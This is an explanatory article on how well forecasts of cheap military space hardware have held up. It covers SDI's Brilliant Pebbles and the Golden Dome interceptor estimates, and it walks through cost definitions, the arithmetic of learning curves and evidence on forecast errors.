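# Forecasts of cheap military space hardware: their track record, and what it implies for AI-driven automation

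## What has been promised about cheap space weapons, and how can such a forecast be scored?

Military space hardware comprises the rockets, satellites and orbiting weapons that armed forces buy for use in or through space. It is expensive, partly because makers usually build it in small numbers and can seldom repair it after launch. Since the 1970s, officials, engineers and companies in the United States have repeatedly forecast that some new technology would soon make a costly strategic system affordable in large numbers. That technology was the reusable spaceplane in the 1970s, consumer electronics in the 1980s, and later the reusable booster. Some forecasters now expect artificial intelligence to run factories whose robots build more robots.

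The forecasts concern interceptors, rockets and satellites. A space-based interceptor is a satellite that carries a small rocket meant to destroy a ballistic missile by colliding with it. Launch rockets put interceptors and other payloads into orbit, usually for a price set per kilogram. Other military satellites watch for missile launches, track targets and relay messages.

An early, clear version of the claim comes from President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile-defence programme announced in 1983. By April 1989 its managers had settled on Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptors that would each find and strike a missile without outside guidance. Pentagon officials said in the Los Angeles Times' *'Brilliant Pebbles' a Last Hope?* that advances in sensors, computers and thrusters would bring the cost below $500,000 apiece. "The issue is mass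 production," said Charles Infosino, who oversaw the project and compared it to building Fords on an assembly line. Thirty-seven years later General Michael Guetlein, who runs the Trump administration's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, made a similar case to Congress. In testimony quoted in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), he said that outside estimators take an old system's cost and multiply it, while his own programme is "laser focused on affordability".

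The claim has some basis, because launch did become much cheaper. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) credits that drop in cost with making possible Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation of more than 10,000 satellites. But a forecaster who correctly predicts cheaper launch can still be wrong about the weapon being launched.

### Why an orbiting defence needs so many satellites

The best time to hit a long-range missile is the boost phase, the first three to five minutes of flight, while its motors burn. The missile is then hard to hide and still carries all its warheads, as many as ten on a Soviet missile of the 1980s. An interceptor has to be close by to arrive in time, so it has to be in low Earth orbit, a few hundred to about 2,000 kilometres up.

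A satellite in low orbit cannot stay above a launch site. It circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half and spends most of that time over oceans and countries of no interest. To keep one interceptor in reach at every moment, the defender needs many others in orbit to take its place. Pentagon researchers understood this in 1960. Baucom (2004), in *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles*, quotes a paper from that year which warned that such a defence needs many thousands of interceptors, with only a small fraction in position to attack at any moment.

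The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of programmes for Congress, calculated in May 2026 how many orbiting interceptors the Golden Dome missile defence would need. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the analysis. CBO assumed an attack by ten missiles at once, with two shots at each, so 20 interceptors must always be in reach. That requires 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for every one in position, a proportion engineers call the absentee ratio. The interceptors would fly at 300 to 500 kilometres, where drag from the thin air brings them down after about five years. The operator would therefore launch nearly 1,600 replacements a year and use roughly 30,000 satellites over two decades.

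At that volume, an error of $1 million in the price of one satellite becomes an error of $30 billion in the price of the defence. The volume also makes mass production attractive to forecasters because of the learning curve, the pattern in which unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

### What a "cost" can include

Much of the disagreement over prices is about which costs to count. Geran (1987), in *Strategic Defense*, an estimate from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favoured SDI, shows how one plan can produce very different figures. Defense Department studies put an interceptor at about $1.5 million. Launching it would add $750,000, and its share of the satellite carrying it another $2.25 million, for a total of $4.5 million. Eleven thousand interceptors would therefore cost about $50 billion. Ground-based missiles, sensors and radars brought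 the whole defence to $118.5 billion in 1987 dollars. That sum still left out operation and maintenance, and Geran conceded that nobody had adequately studied the cost of the battle-management computers.

Cost analysts distinguish between first-unit, average unit and marginal cost. First-unit cost is the cost of making the first production item, excluding development. Average unit cost is total production cost divided by the number of items made, so it depends on how many the buyer takes. Marginal cost is the cost of making one more item, and it matters most in an arms race because the attacker can also buy more missiles. Donohue (1994), in *Star Wars*, describes a study that the research institute RAND did for the Pentagon between 1984 and 1986. RAND estimated that, with the designs then on offer, the defender would have to spend $1.50 to $5.80 to offset each extra dollar the attacker spent,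 even under assumptions that mostly favoured the defence. Donohue insists on counting the same kinds of cost for both sides. The purchase price of a satellite that runs for 15 years without maintenance already covers most of its upkeep, so a fair comparison also includes upkeep in the cost of the attacker's missiles.

Programme cost adds development and construction to production. Life-cycle cost is the widest measure, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, defines in *Types of Cost Estimates* as all costs from first concept to disposal, from any budget, including money already spent. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used the term more narrowly in 2012, when their life-cycle cost estimates for missile defences left out past and committed spending on existing programmes as sunk cost.

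CBO's cost figures for the interceptor layer vary widely depending on what they include. The first 7,800 satellites, at an average of $22 million each, would cost about $172 billion. Acquiring the layer and replenishing it for 20 years would cost $723 billion, and operating it would bring the total to $743 billion.

Cost also differs from price. The maker's cost is what the company spends on labour, materials and plant. The buyer's price includes the company's profit and any extra testing, paperwork or security the contract requires. A company can set its price below cost to win a market, and one without competitors can halve its costs without lowering its price. A forecast of what the military will pay should therefore be scored against what it paid.

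### Whose number it is

Lowell Wood, the physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who devised Brilliant Pebbles, told a conference in March 1988 that mass production and commercial parts might cut the cost of one interceptor to as low as $100,000. Baucom reports that at that price, even a fleet of 100,000 would cost only about $10 billion. Wood's figure was a design target. The Pentagon's "should cost" estimate is similar, in that analysts challenge every element of expense and assume that the savings will be achieved. The National Academies used "should cost" for the bottom of their range and "will cost", which assumes business as usual based on comparable past programmes, for the top.

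Advocates want the government to buy the system, but their estimates can still be careful. Geran added up the cost of the hardware piece by piece, and dismissed the critics' estimate of $1 trillion but also thought the $40 billion estimate from High Frontier, a pro-defence group, was too low. According to Donohue, RAND's team preferred data from working engineers to the arguments of SDI advocates "several steps removed" from the technology. That was probably wise, though many of those engineers worked for companies that hoped to build the system, and Geran had consulted some of the same companies.

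An approved programme baseline carries more weight. It is the estimate a department adopts when it commits to a programme, and it gives a cost for a particular design, quantity and schedule. Cost growth usually means the increase over this estimate for the same quantity.

An independent cost estimate comes from a body that neither runs nor sells the programme. GAO also requires the estimators to work from the same detailed technical information as the programme office. CBO's estimate for Golden Dome meets only the first condition. The Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), so CBO had to price a notional design of its own rather than Guetlein's programme. CBO put a system that would carry out the president's executive order at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, in 2026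 dollars. Guetlein's figure is $185 billion over ten years. CBO suggests that the Pentagon may be planning something smaller, counting on other budgets to pay for part of it, or both. Until the Pentagon publishes its design, the difference between the two figures cannot count as an overrun.

### The scoring rule

Scoring a forecast takes an outcome for the same item, with the same scope, in the same year's money, and a due date that has passed. Then the arithmetic is one division:

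score = actual cost ÷ forecast cost

A score of 1 means the forecast was right, 3 means the buyer paid three times the promised sum, and anything below 1 means the buyer paid less than promised. Lateness needs a separate entry, because a system can meet its promised price but arrive ten years late. It is measured from the original date. According to *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), President Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years. Guetlein now describes a second stage that ends in 2035, but this is a new forecast and does not extend the original deadline.

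The "same item" condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Wood's interceptor of 1988 was to weigh between 1.5 and 2.5 kilograms. The Brilliant Pebble that the Los Angeles Times described a year later was a 45-kilogram rocket with a 4.5-kilogram projectile. The $500,000 price is five times the $100,000 price, but both are forecasts, and they are for different machines. Differences in quantity cause a similar problem. A price that depends on building thousands is a poor guide to the price in a batch of fifty, and if the buyer stops at fifty, the score should record that the expected volume never came.

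The most routine correction is for inflation. Then-year dollars are the sums people actually pay, inflation included. Constant dollars restate those sums at the prices of one chosen year. GAO's *Inflation Adjustments* warns that the choice of price index can raise or lower an estimate. It cites the US Coast Guard, which applied a flat 3% annual inflation rate, based on consumer prices, to its ship-maintenance costs and could not document why.

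Wood's $100,000 in 1988 dollars is about $282,000 in July 2026 dollars. The US consumer price index averaged 118.3 in 1988, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 333.918 for July 2026, an increase by a factor of about 2.82.

The consumer price index, though, tracks things like rent, food and medical care, not the price of building an interceptor. The National Academies instead used Air Force indices, which have separate rates for pay, fuel, research and missile procurement. The consumer index rose by about 2.8% a year over those 38 years. The other rates below are assumptions, chosen to show how much the results would change if a defence index had risen slightly slower or faster.

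| Index | Average rise per year | $100,000 of 1988 in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Defence index, one point slower | 1.8% | $195,000 |
| Defence index, half a point slower | 2.3% | $234,000 |
| Consumer price index | 2.8% | $282,000 |
| Defence index, half a point faster | 3.3% | $339,000 |
| Defence index, one point faster | 3.8% | $408,000 |

The answer doubles between the top and bottom rows, though the hardware is the same. The choice of index matters more when the error being measured is small. CBO's $22 million satellite costs 78 times Wood's figure on the consumer index, and 65 or 94 times on an index that rises half a point faster or slower. This ratio doesn't score Wood's forecast, because CBO's satellite is a different machine and its price is also an estimate. Still, no plausible index would close a gap that large. But if a programme seems to have overrun by 40%, the choice of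 index can determine whether it overran at all.

### Systems that were never built

Brilliant Pebbles never reached production. Baucom attributes the cancellation to opposition in Congress and a lack of interest in the Clinton administration. Wood had forecast that the United States would soon have thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit, and that a factory could produce them for $100,000 each. The first forecast failed, but the second remains untested because nobody built the factory.

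These cancelled programmes should stay in the record. Governments have good reason to cancel systems whose cost estimates are rising, so a list of only finished programmes would probably make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. But a cancellation does not by itself prove that the forecast price was wrong, since treaties, elections and the end of the Cold War also end programmes. Each cancelled programme should be recorded as "deployment failed, unit price untested", alongside the last independent cost estimate before cancellation, which is weaker evidence of where the cost was heading.

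Golden Dome's interceptors could still fall into that category. The Arms Control Association reports that twelve contractors had passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are to begin in 2027. Contracts for a full constellation would follow only if Guetlein's office judges it feasible.

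## How does unit cost fall as more are made, and how well can that be predicted?

An interceptor that no factory has mass-produced has no price history. To say what the 7,800th will cost, an estimator needs the cost of the first one and the rate at which cost falls as the factory makes more. The learning curve is the usual source for that rate. Its formula is

C(n) = C1 × n^(−b)

where C1 is the first-unit cost, C(n) is the cost of the nth item, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each time n doubles, the cost drops to 2^(−b) of its previous level, and this fraction is the progress ratio. If b is 0.152, the progress ratio is 90%, so the second item costs 90% of the first, the fourth 81% and the eighth 73%. A lower ratio means a steeper fall.

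Small differences in the ratio compound over a long production run:

| Progress ratio | Cost of item 100, as a share of the first | Item 1,000 | Item 30,000 | Doublings for a tenfold fall | Items for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71% | 60% | 47% | 45 | 33 trillion |
| 90% | 50% | 35% | 21% | 22 | 3.8 million |
| 85% | 34% | 20% | 9% | 14 | 18,000 |
| 80% | 23% | 11% | 4% | 10 | 1,300 |

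On an 80% learning curve, where each doubling of production cuts unit cost by 20%, the last of the 30,000 satellites in CBO's estimate would cost less than a fifth of what it would on a 90% curve. On a 95% curve, no plausible order would be large enough to cut unit cost tenfold.

At a constant production rate, each doubling of cumulative output takes longer than the one before. If a factory makes 1,600 interceptors a year from the start, which is about CBO's replacement rate, it completes more than ten doublings in its first year. The next four take one, two, four and eight years. At a progress ratio of 85%, the unit cost falls by 82% in the first year and by less than half over the following fifteen. Real factories take longer to reach full production, but their later doublings slow in the same way. A producer that has already made thousands of something can keep its costs falling at a steady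 yearly pace only if its output keeps growing by a steady percentage.

### Two curves with the same name

The idea goes back to "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", a 1936 article by the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a review from the 1960s, Wright's hypothesis concerned the cumulative average, which is the average labour cost of all the aircraft made so far. In the 1940s, J. R. Crawford applied the same formula to the cost of each unit, which is how C(n) is defined above.

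The two forms give different answers from the same ratio. If the first item costs $100 million and the progress ratio is 80%, the first two items average $80 million in Wright's form, so the second costs $60 million. In Crawford's form, the second costs $80 million. Over a long run, the total in Crawford's form approaches 1 ÷ (1 − b) times the total in Wright's. At 85%, Crawford's total is about 31% higher, so a bidder who quotes "an 85% curve" without naming the form leaves room for a dispute of that size. At 80%, it is about 47% higher.

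### What brings the cost down

In some industries, "learning" mostly means that workers get quicker with practice. Benkard argues in *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of airliner production, that the gains there come mainly from a more experienced workforce, because aircraft are so large and factories complete so few of them. In chemical plants and chip factories, the gains come from engineers who keep adjusting the process.

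Other evidence suggests that workers' learning explains less of the fall in unit cost. Brent Johnstone, a cost estimator in the military aircraft industry, cites a 1981 study that attributed 78% of cost improvement to causes other than operator learning, such as tooling, design engineering and management controls (ICEAA's *Journal of Cost Analysis and Parametrics*, 2026). CNA, a research organisation that works on defence costs, also counts as "learning" the savings a manufacturer makes by finding cheaper suppliers or signing long-term contracts with quantity discounts.

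The distinction matters because some of these savings require investment. American shipyards built Liberty cargo ships with fewer and fewer hours of labour during the Second World War, and an early study attributed this to experience. Peter Thompson later assembled better data on the yards' equipment and found that most of the improvement came from additional capital. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) recounts this dispute. It also cites a 1945 finding that rates of cost reduction differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard, which suggests that management mattered. An estimator who applies one factory's progress ratio to another is therefore assuming that the second has similar management and investment, which it might not.

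### Experience or the passage of time?

Most learning curves cannot show that making more of a product made it cheaper. People buy more when the price falls, so falling prices may have caused the rise in output. Costs may also fall over time as materials, tools and methods improve across the economy. When output grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative output does too, so a statistician cannot separate the effect of making more from the effect of time.

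Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used the Second World War to avoid this problem. The US armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of cost, and their orders rose steeply, levelled off and then fell. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the spring of 1944. The hours of labour per car kept falling even so, as one would expect if accumulated experience mattered more than the current rate of production.

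The researchers assembled three sets of data: 152 monthly series of labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and ten indices of contract prices. When they considered experience alone, they found that labour hours fell by about 20% for each doubling of cumulative production, the same figure Wright had found. Unit costs for the 523 products fell much more slowly, which works out at about 7% per doubling (a progress ratio of about 93%).

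Part of this gap reflects the mix of products, since the labour data come overwhelmingly from the fast-improving aircraft industry. Another possible reason is that factories were replacing labour with machinery, which reduces hours but adds other costs. In either case, applying the 80% figure from aircraft labour to the full price of a weapon is risky, because the thousandth item costs 11% of the first at 80% but nearly half at 93%.

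When the researchers allowed for a steady trend over time, the estimated effect of experience was smaller. Time accounted for 33% of the fall in labour hours, 60% of the fall in unit costs and 54% of the fall in contract prices. They concluded that, overall, experience and time contributed roughly equally. A government that places a very large order can therefore expect to speed up the fall in cost, but by less than a simple learning curve implies, because part of the fall comes with time regardless of the size of the order.

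They also point out that this may apply less well to other cases, because wartime plants mostly built fixed designs. Aircraft makers sent finished planes to separate Air Force centres to be fitted with weapons, which changed more often. The manufacturers of the B-17 bomber froze its design after building only 134 of the eventual 6,981, and later versions differed little. Few peacetime customers are willing to leave a design unchanged for that long.

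### Progress ratios for aircraft and spacecraft

*Learning Rate Sensitivity Model* (Brown and Anderson, 2018) describes how The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to US military space programmes, checks bids for large constellations. The paper starts from a survey by Linda Argote and Dennis Epple of more than 100 manufacturing processes. The most common progress ratio was about 81%, but ratios ranged from 54% to 108%. A ratio above 100% means that unit cost rose as more were made.

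Peter Meisl and Lana Morales drew up the learning-curve guidelines used for spacecraft in 1994, from selected satellites. The ratios, in Wright's cumulative-average form, are 95% for the first ten units, 90% for units 11 to 50, and 85% beyond 50. The 95% reflects the fact that most space programmes produced fewer than five copies, with long gaps between them and little incentive to cut the unit cost. In some cases analysts saw no learning at all. The 85% was largely an extrapolation, since Brown and Anderson still called runs of hundreds of spacecraft unprecedented in 2018.

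| Product and measure | Sample | Progress ratio | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime aircraft, ships and vehicles, labour hours | 152 series | about 80% | Lafond and colleagues |
| Wartime munitions, unit cost | 523 products | about 93% | Lafond and colleagues |
| Wartime contract prices | 7 series | about 87% | Lafond and colleagues |
| L-1011 airliner, labour hours, first 112 aircraft | 1 programme | 70% | Benkard |
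| L-1011 airliner, labour hours, nearly the whole run | 1 programme | 82% | Benkard |
| Manufacturing in general | over 100 processes | 81% most common, 54% to 108% | Brown and Anderson |
| Spacecraft, guideline for estimators | selected satellites | 95%, then 90%, then 85% | Brown and Anderson |

Brown and Anderson show how much the choice of learning ratio affects estimated cost. They priced a generic commercial constellation of 500 satellites, including 25 launches, at every ratio in the survey's range. The programme costs $5.6 billion at 80%, $8.7 billion at 85%, $14.4 billion at 90%, and $43 billion with no learning.

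They then imagine a company that offers to build the same constellation for $3 billion and says it expects an 80% curve. These claims are inconsistent, because $3 billion requires a ratio of about 70%. The company must either be counting on exceptionally fast learning or have assumed a very low first-unit cost. The same test is useful for any cheap-constellation forecast, because it needs only the promised total, the quantity and an independent estimate of the first unit's cost. It gives a ratio that can be compared with what other industries have achieved.

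Unit cost can fall steeply because production started badly. *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* (Johnstone, 2022) gives the example of the B-58, the first supersonic bomber, which used a new kind of bonded honeycomb panel that its makers at first struggled to produce. The first unit was expensive, and the cost of later aircraft fell quickly. An estimator who applied the B-58's steep slope to a low first-unit cost would assume that the next factory could make the same savings without having had the same problems.

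### Forgetting

The standard formula for predicting unit cost gives an item made ten years ago the same weight as one made last month. Benkard tested this assumption using Lockheed's records of the labour hours spent on each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar wide-body airliners it built between 1970 and 1984.

The hours needed to build each aircraft fell over the first 112, as in a standard learning curve. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first, and Lockheed never built another in so few. Hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st aircraft, completed in March 1980.

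Benkard could account for the increase with a model in which the company's experience decays. Adding decay cut the model's unexplained variation by more than three-quarters. On his preferred estimate, 61% of the experience Lockheed had at the start of a year remained at the end. A strike in late 1977, when the factory was building few aircraft anyway, did not account for the increase, and neither did the price of materials or the cost of changing the rate of production.

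Turnover was probably a large part of the cause. Lockheed's output swung between four and 42 aircraft a year, so it laid people off and later had to train replacements. The union contract made this worse by letting senior workers move into better jobs as they opened up and displace junior colleagues during cuts, so a single vacancy could lead to changes in as many as ten positions.

Benkard's estimates also imply that if a factory like Lockheed's stopped production for a year and kept 61% of its experience, its next aircraft would take about 36% more labour than the last one before the break.

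Forgetting also limits how far the cost can fall. A factory with constant output eventually loses as much experience each month as it gains. At Benkard's rate of decay, this happens when its stock of experience equals about 25 months of production. For a plant that makes 1,600 interceptors a year, that is the experience of building about 3,300 interceptors, however many it has built in total. Labour per unit would then stop falling, whereas under the standard curve it would fall indefinitely.

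Lockheed's case may be extreme. Benkard doubts that forgetting matters in every industry, and notes that researchers had documented it only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all depend heavily on labour and have high turnover. There might be much less forgetting in an interceptor plant with more machines and a steadier workforce. Brown and Anderson note that estimators usually expect automation to flatten the learning curve as well, because a machine repeats a task the same way each time. They allow that machine learning could change this.

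### Redesign

Lockheed's hours also rose because in 1978 it began building a shorter version, the L-1011-500, on the same line. The two versions were similar, yet Benkard estimates that only about 70% of the experience carried over. The first of the new model took about 25% more labour than another of the old model would have. Building the two side by side in equal numbers would keep labour about 11% higher for both.

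Johnstone, in the estimators' journal, distinguishes two kinds of disruption. After an ordinary engineering change, the hours per unit jump and then return fairly quickly to the old curve. When a factory builds several variants together, the extra hours can persist for the whole programme.

A redesign can raise unit cost sharply before further production brings it down again. Suppose a satellite maker has produced 7,800 interceptors at a progress ratio of 85%, so that the latest costs 12% of the first. It then introduces a version in which 30% of the work, measured by its first-unit cost, is entirely new and starts its own learning curve. The first interceptor of the new version costs 39% of the original first unit, more than three times as much as the one before it. The hundredth costs 19% and the thousandth 14%. The redesign is therefore tolerable for a buyer who will take thousands more,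 but very expensive for one who wants a few dozen.

Low-orbit satellites are prone to this kind of design change, because a military that has to replace them every five years or so will want better sensors or a response to new missiles. It might also want several suppliers, which would divide the production experience between factories. RAND's analysts used learning curves to estimate the cost of missile defences in the 1980s, and they knew that the method assumed a fixed design, an uninterrupted flow of parts and predictable production rates. Donohue wrote that if those assumptions failed, the actual cost would usually be higher than the estimate.

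### The rate of production

Advocates of mass production are often thinking of how many items a factory makes each year, not how many it has made in total. A higher rate spreads the cost of buildings and management over more items and can justify better tools, but past a certain point the factory needs overtime, extra shifts or a second line. *Factors Affecting the Unit Cost of Weapon Systems*, a thesis that models the cost history of three missile systems, therefore proposes a U-shaped relationship, with unit cost lowest at some middle rate.

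Analysts have found it hard to separate the effect of production rate on unit cost from that of quantity, because the two tend to rise together. A well-known study by Bemis seemed to show that estimators should include both. On average, quantity alone accounted for 79% of the variation in unit cost, rate alone for 69%, and the two together for 97%. Johnstone (2017) looked at the individual programmes behind those averages. In four of them, the combined equation implied that a higher production rate made each unit more expensive. That may be true, but an equation with two closely related variables can also fit the data very well while dividing the effect between them almost at random.

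The wartime data are better suited to testing the effect of production rate because production fell as well as rose. Once Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer had allowed for experience and time, monthly output made almost no difference. Benkard also found that the current rate explained little by itself. In his model, the rate matters indirectly because a busy factory gains experience faster than it loses it. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) study a production-rate model for military aircraft, hoping to reduce cost growth.

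### How good are the forecasts?

Alchian finished *Reliability of Progress Curves in Airframe Production* (1963) for RAND by 1949, but could not publish it for years because his sources were classified. He had been looking for ways to estimate the cost of alternative weapon systems, and wartime airframe data showed him that it would have been a mistake to relate cost to the rate of output while ignoring the quantity produced. Benkard reports that Alchian fitted curves to 22 types of military aircraft and concluded that each type had its own rate of learning. A forecaster can therefore measure the rate for a new aircraft only after the factory has built many of them.

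*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws of falling cost on 62 technologies, a wider range of products than earlier studies had covered. It used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened next. Wright's law, in which cost falls as a power of cumulative production, gave the best forecasts.

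*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested forecasts against past data for 51 products and found that Wright's law only slightly outperformed assuming that cost falls by the same percentage every year. For most of the products, cumulative output grew so steadily that the two methods gave nearly the same forecasts.

The more useful result is a formula for how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. It builds on Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who treated falling costs as a random walk with a downward trend. If production grows steadily, then

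expected squared error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where the error is in the logarithm of cost, σ measures the random yearly change in cost that the curve does not explain, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. The first term in the brackets comes from future surprises, which accumulate. The second comes from having misjudged the slope, and it soon dominates when the record is short.

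Solar panels have a σ of about 0.145. A ten-year forecast of their cost, based on five yearly changes, is typically off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, so even a correctly made forecast could be half or double the true cost. For wind turbines, whose costs moved more smoothly, the factor is about 1.3.

These tests made forecasting easier in two ways that matter for weapons. They used the true figures for future production, whereas a military planner has to guess how many units Congress will fund. They also started from a set of technologies that had shown significant improvement. Most were chemicals, energy technologies, electronics and consumer goods, and none were missiles, rockets or satellites.

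*Guidelines and Metrics for Assessing Space System Cost Estimates*, a RAND handbook by Fox and Brancato, reports that aerospace analysts who used early batches to predict the labour hours of later ones had errors of about 25% in either direction (quoted in Johnstone 2022). Errors were this large even in the best conditions, when nearly identical products were made in large batches in one factory, with no breaks or design changes.

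### Why a good fit is not a good forecast

The costs of a finished programme often form a fairly straight line on logarithmic scales, but they may still have been hard to predict during production. After 112 L-1011s, in the fifth year of production, an analyst would have seen a steady progress ratio of about 70%, and could not have known what would go wrong over the remaining nine years or so. Extending that line to the 238th aircraft gives a further fall in labour of about a third, but the 238th took more labour than the 112th.

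Even in hindsight, the ratio depends on the data used. Benkard's fit to 238 aircraft gives 82%, while Argote and Epple's survey, as Brown and Anderson report it, lists the same airliner at 108%. An estimator looking for a precedent could choose either figure.

Johnstone gives a more general reason why straight lines mislead, which is that the cost curve on many programmes is S-shaped. Costs fall slowly during development, when engineers keep changing the design and parts arrive late. They fall steeply in early production as the factory solves its most obvious problems, then level off because the remaining problems are harder. An estimator who extends the slope from development will therefore tend to forecast too high a cost, while one who extends it from early production will forecast too low. The second error is tempting because a programme's figures look most impressive in early production.

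He gives a hypothetical example of how an error can enter a forecast before production begins. An estimator plans 300 aircraft with a three-part curve: 86% during development, 72% in early production and 82% later. A manager finds it hard to persuade others to accept this, so he replaces it with one straight line between the same first and last costs, which assumes that savings arrive sooner. If the estimator was right, the first two production batches overrun by 21% and 15%.

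A forecast for a space-based interceptor has less data behind it than any of these, because nobody has made a first production unit. C1 is therefore an estimate, and if it is off by 50%, so is the estimate for every later unit. The slope has to come from other products. At 85%, the satellite guideline for long runs, the 7,800th interceptor would cost 12% as much as the first. At 90% it would cost 26% as much, more than twice the 85% figure. Both figures assume that someone buys all 7,800.

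## What were the interceptors of the Strategic Defense Initiative expected to cost?

The managers of the Strategic Defense Initiative began publishing prices for interceptors years before they had any. Their first complete plan was Phase I, which Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger approved in September 1987. It combined orbiting interceptors, ground-based interceptors, several kinds of sensor and a command network to help deter a massive Soviet attack. Satellites called "garages" would each hold about ten of the orbiting interceptors and supply them with power, communications and targeting.

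### Phase I

Baucom reports that the estimated cost had risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion by April 1988, and a Senate subcommittee asked the programme's director, Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, to explain why. His office, the SDI Organization (SDIO), had already produced a higher estimate in June 1987. In *GAO's Views on SDIO's Phase I Cost Estimate*, Conahan (1989) told Congress that this estimate was between $75.6 billion and $145.7 billion in 1988 dollars, and that SDIO then estimated $115.4 billion in June 1988 and $69.1 billion that October.

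Pentagon officials told a sceptical joint hearing that the latest reduction came mainly from buying fewer interceptors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panels Skeptical of $46-Billion Cut in Early Phase of ‘Star Wars’*. Conahan, a senior GAO official, compared the October figure with the top of the 1987 range and found other causes as well. The estimated cost of the orbiting interceptors had fallen from $69.3 billion to $17.7 billion, which accounted for two-thirds of the whole reduction. Halving their number saved $18.8 billion, a simpler design and fewer tests saved $18.7 billion, and the other $14.1 billion came from using a different cost model.

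A cost model of this kind predicts a system's cost from the costs of earlier systems, using characteristics such as weight. In 1987 the estimators relied on older systems that manufacturers had built one at a time, with a great deal of labour. In 1988 the Air Force assumed significant advances in both technology and production efficiency. Nobody had fully designed, built or tested any part of Phase I in the meantime, so this $14.1 billion, though recorded as a saving, was a forecast of cheap production.

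The launch estimate also fell, by $3.2 billion. SDIO had expected to use a new rocket, the Advanced Launch System, which would cut the cost of reaching orbit from $3,000 a pound to $300. Development and launch facilities would cost $17.5 billion, shared with NASA and the Air Force. By October 1988 it was clear that the rocket would not be ready in time, so SDIO planned to adapt an existing missile instead. The estimate fell because the missile needed less development money.

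Some officials thought the new total was too low. The Air Force's reviewers had already added $3.3 billion to the interceptor estimate because they expected delays and extra weight. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1990), SDIO had still understated the cost of Phase I by $2.1 billion through errors and by at least $5 billion through optimistic assumptions. Correcting for both raises the total to at least $76 billion. Operating the system would cost a further $2.8 billion a year, or $42 billion over 15 years.

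### How Brilliant Pebbles was meant to save money

The garages were expensive, and a single Soviet anti-satellite weapon could destroy one along with all its interceptors. SDIO had made the garages cheaper by moving much of their targeting work to 18 large tracking satellites, but Lieutenant General George Monahan, who succeeded Abrahamson in 1989, called these satellites "fat, juicy targets". Lowell Wood proposed eliminating the garages. Each of his self-guided pebbles would orbit alone in a "life jacket", which would supply power, communications and temperature control and drop away before combat.

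Wood believed that most of the technology was only slightly more advanced than that in camcorders and scientific workstations. He thought manufacturers could mass-produce the seeker, the part that finds the target and guides the interceptor to it, for a few tens of thousands of dollars. Having many interceptors would also make individual failures tolerable, as Charles Infosino suggested when he asked in the Los Angeles Times, "So what if we lose a few?"

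Self-sufficient interceptors were also expected to save money elsewhere in the system. A Pentagon study in the autumn of 1989 concluded that they would allow SDIO to drop two-thirds of the tracking satellites, though it would need six more ground-launched sensors. Pebbles that chose targets separately would do so less efficiently than a central computer, so the defence would need more of them. JASON, a group of leading scientists who advise the government, judged that the extra pebbles would probably cost less than the central system they replaced.

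Forecasts of the pebbles' cost differ widely, partly because they cover different things.

| Forecast | What it covers | Total | Per pebble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, March 1988 | One interceptor, mass-produced | – | $100,000 |
| Abrahamson, February 1989 | A system ready in five years | under $25 billion | $2.5–5 million, if it had 5,000 to 10,000 pebbles |
| Pentagon officials, April 1989 | One interceptor | – | under $500,000 |
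| Range of estimates, May 1989 | One interceptor | – | $250,000 to $1 million |
| Canavan and Teller, 1990 | Trial constellation of 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Cooper, writing in 2001 | 1,000 in orbit, each replaced once; launch and 20 years' operation | $11 billion | $5.5 million for each one built |
| Wood, speaking in 2005 | 2,000 in orbit; development and 20 years' operation | $11 billion | $5.5 million |

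Even the $500,000 figure is ambiguous, because the Los Angeles Times gives it once as the cost of building a pebble and once as the cost of building and deploying one. At the $3,000 a pound that Conahan reported, launching the 100-pound rocket would have cost $300,000, not counting its life jacket.

Supporters sometimes compared costs that had been calculated differently. The Heritage Foundation's *Brilliant Pebbles* compared a pebble costing several hundred thousand dollars with a garage interceptor costing $9 million, which made the pebble twenty or thirty times cheaper. But the $9 million was the cost of the whole interceptor element, $18 billion, divided by 2,000 interceptors. Dividing Abrahamson's $25 billion in the same way gives $2.5–5 million a pebble. That would still be a large saving, but it makes the pebble only two to four times cheaper.

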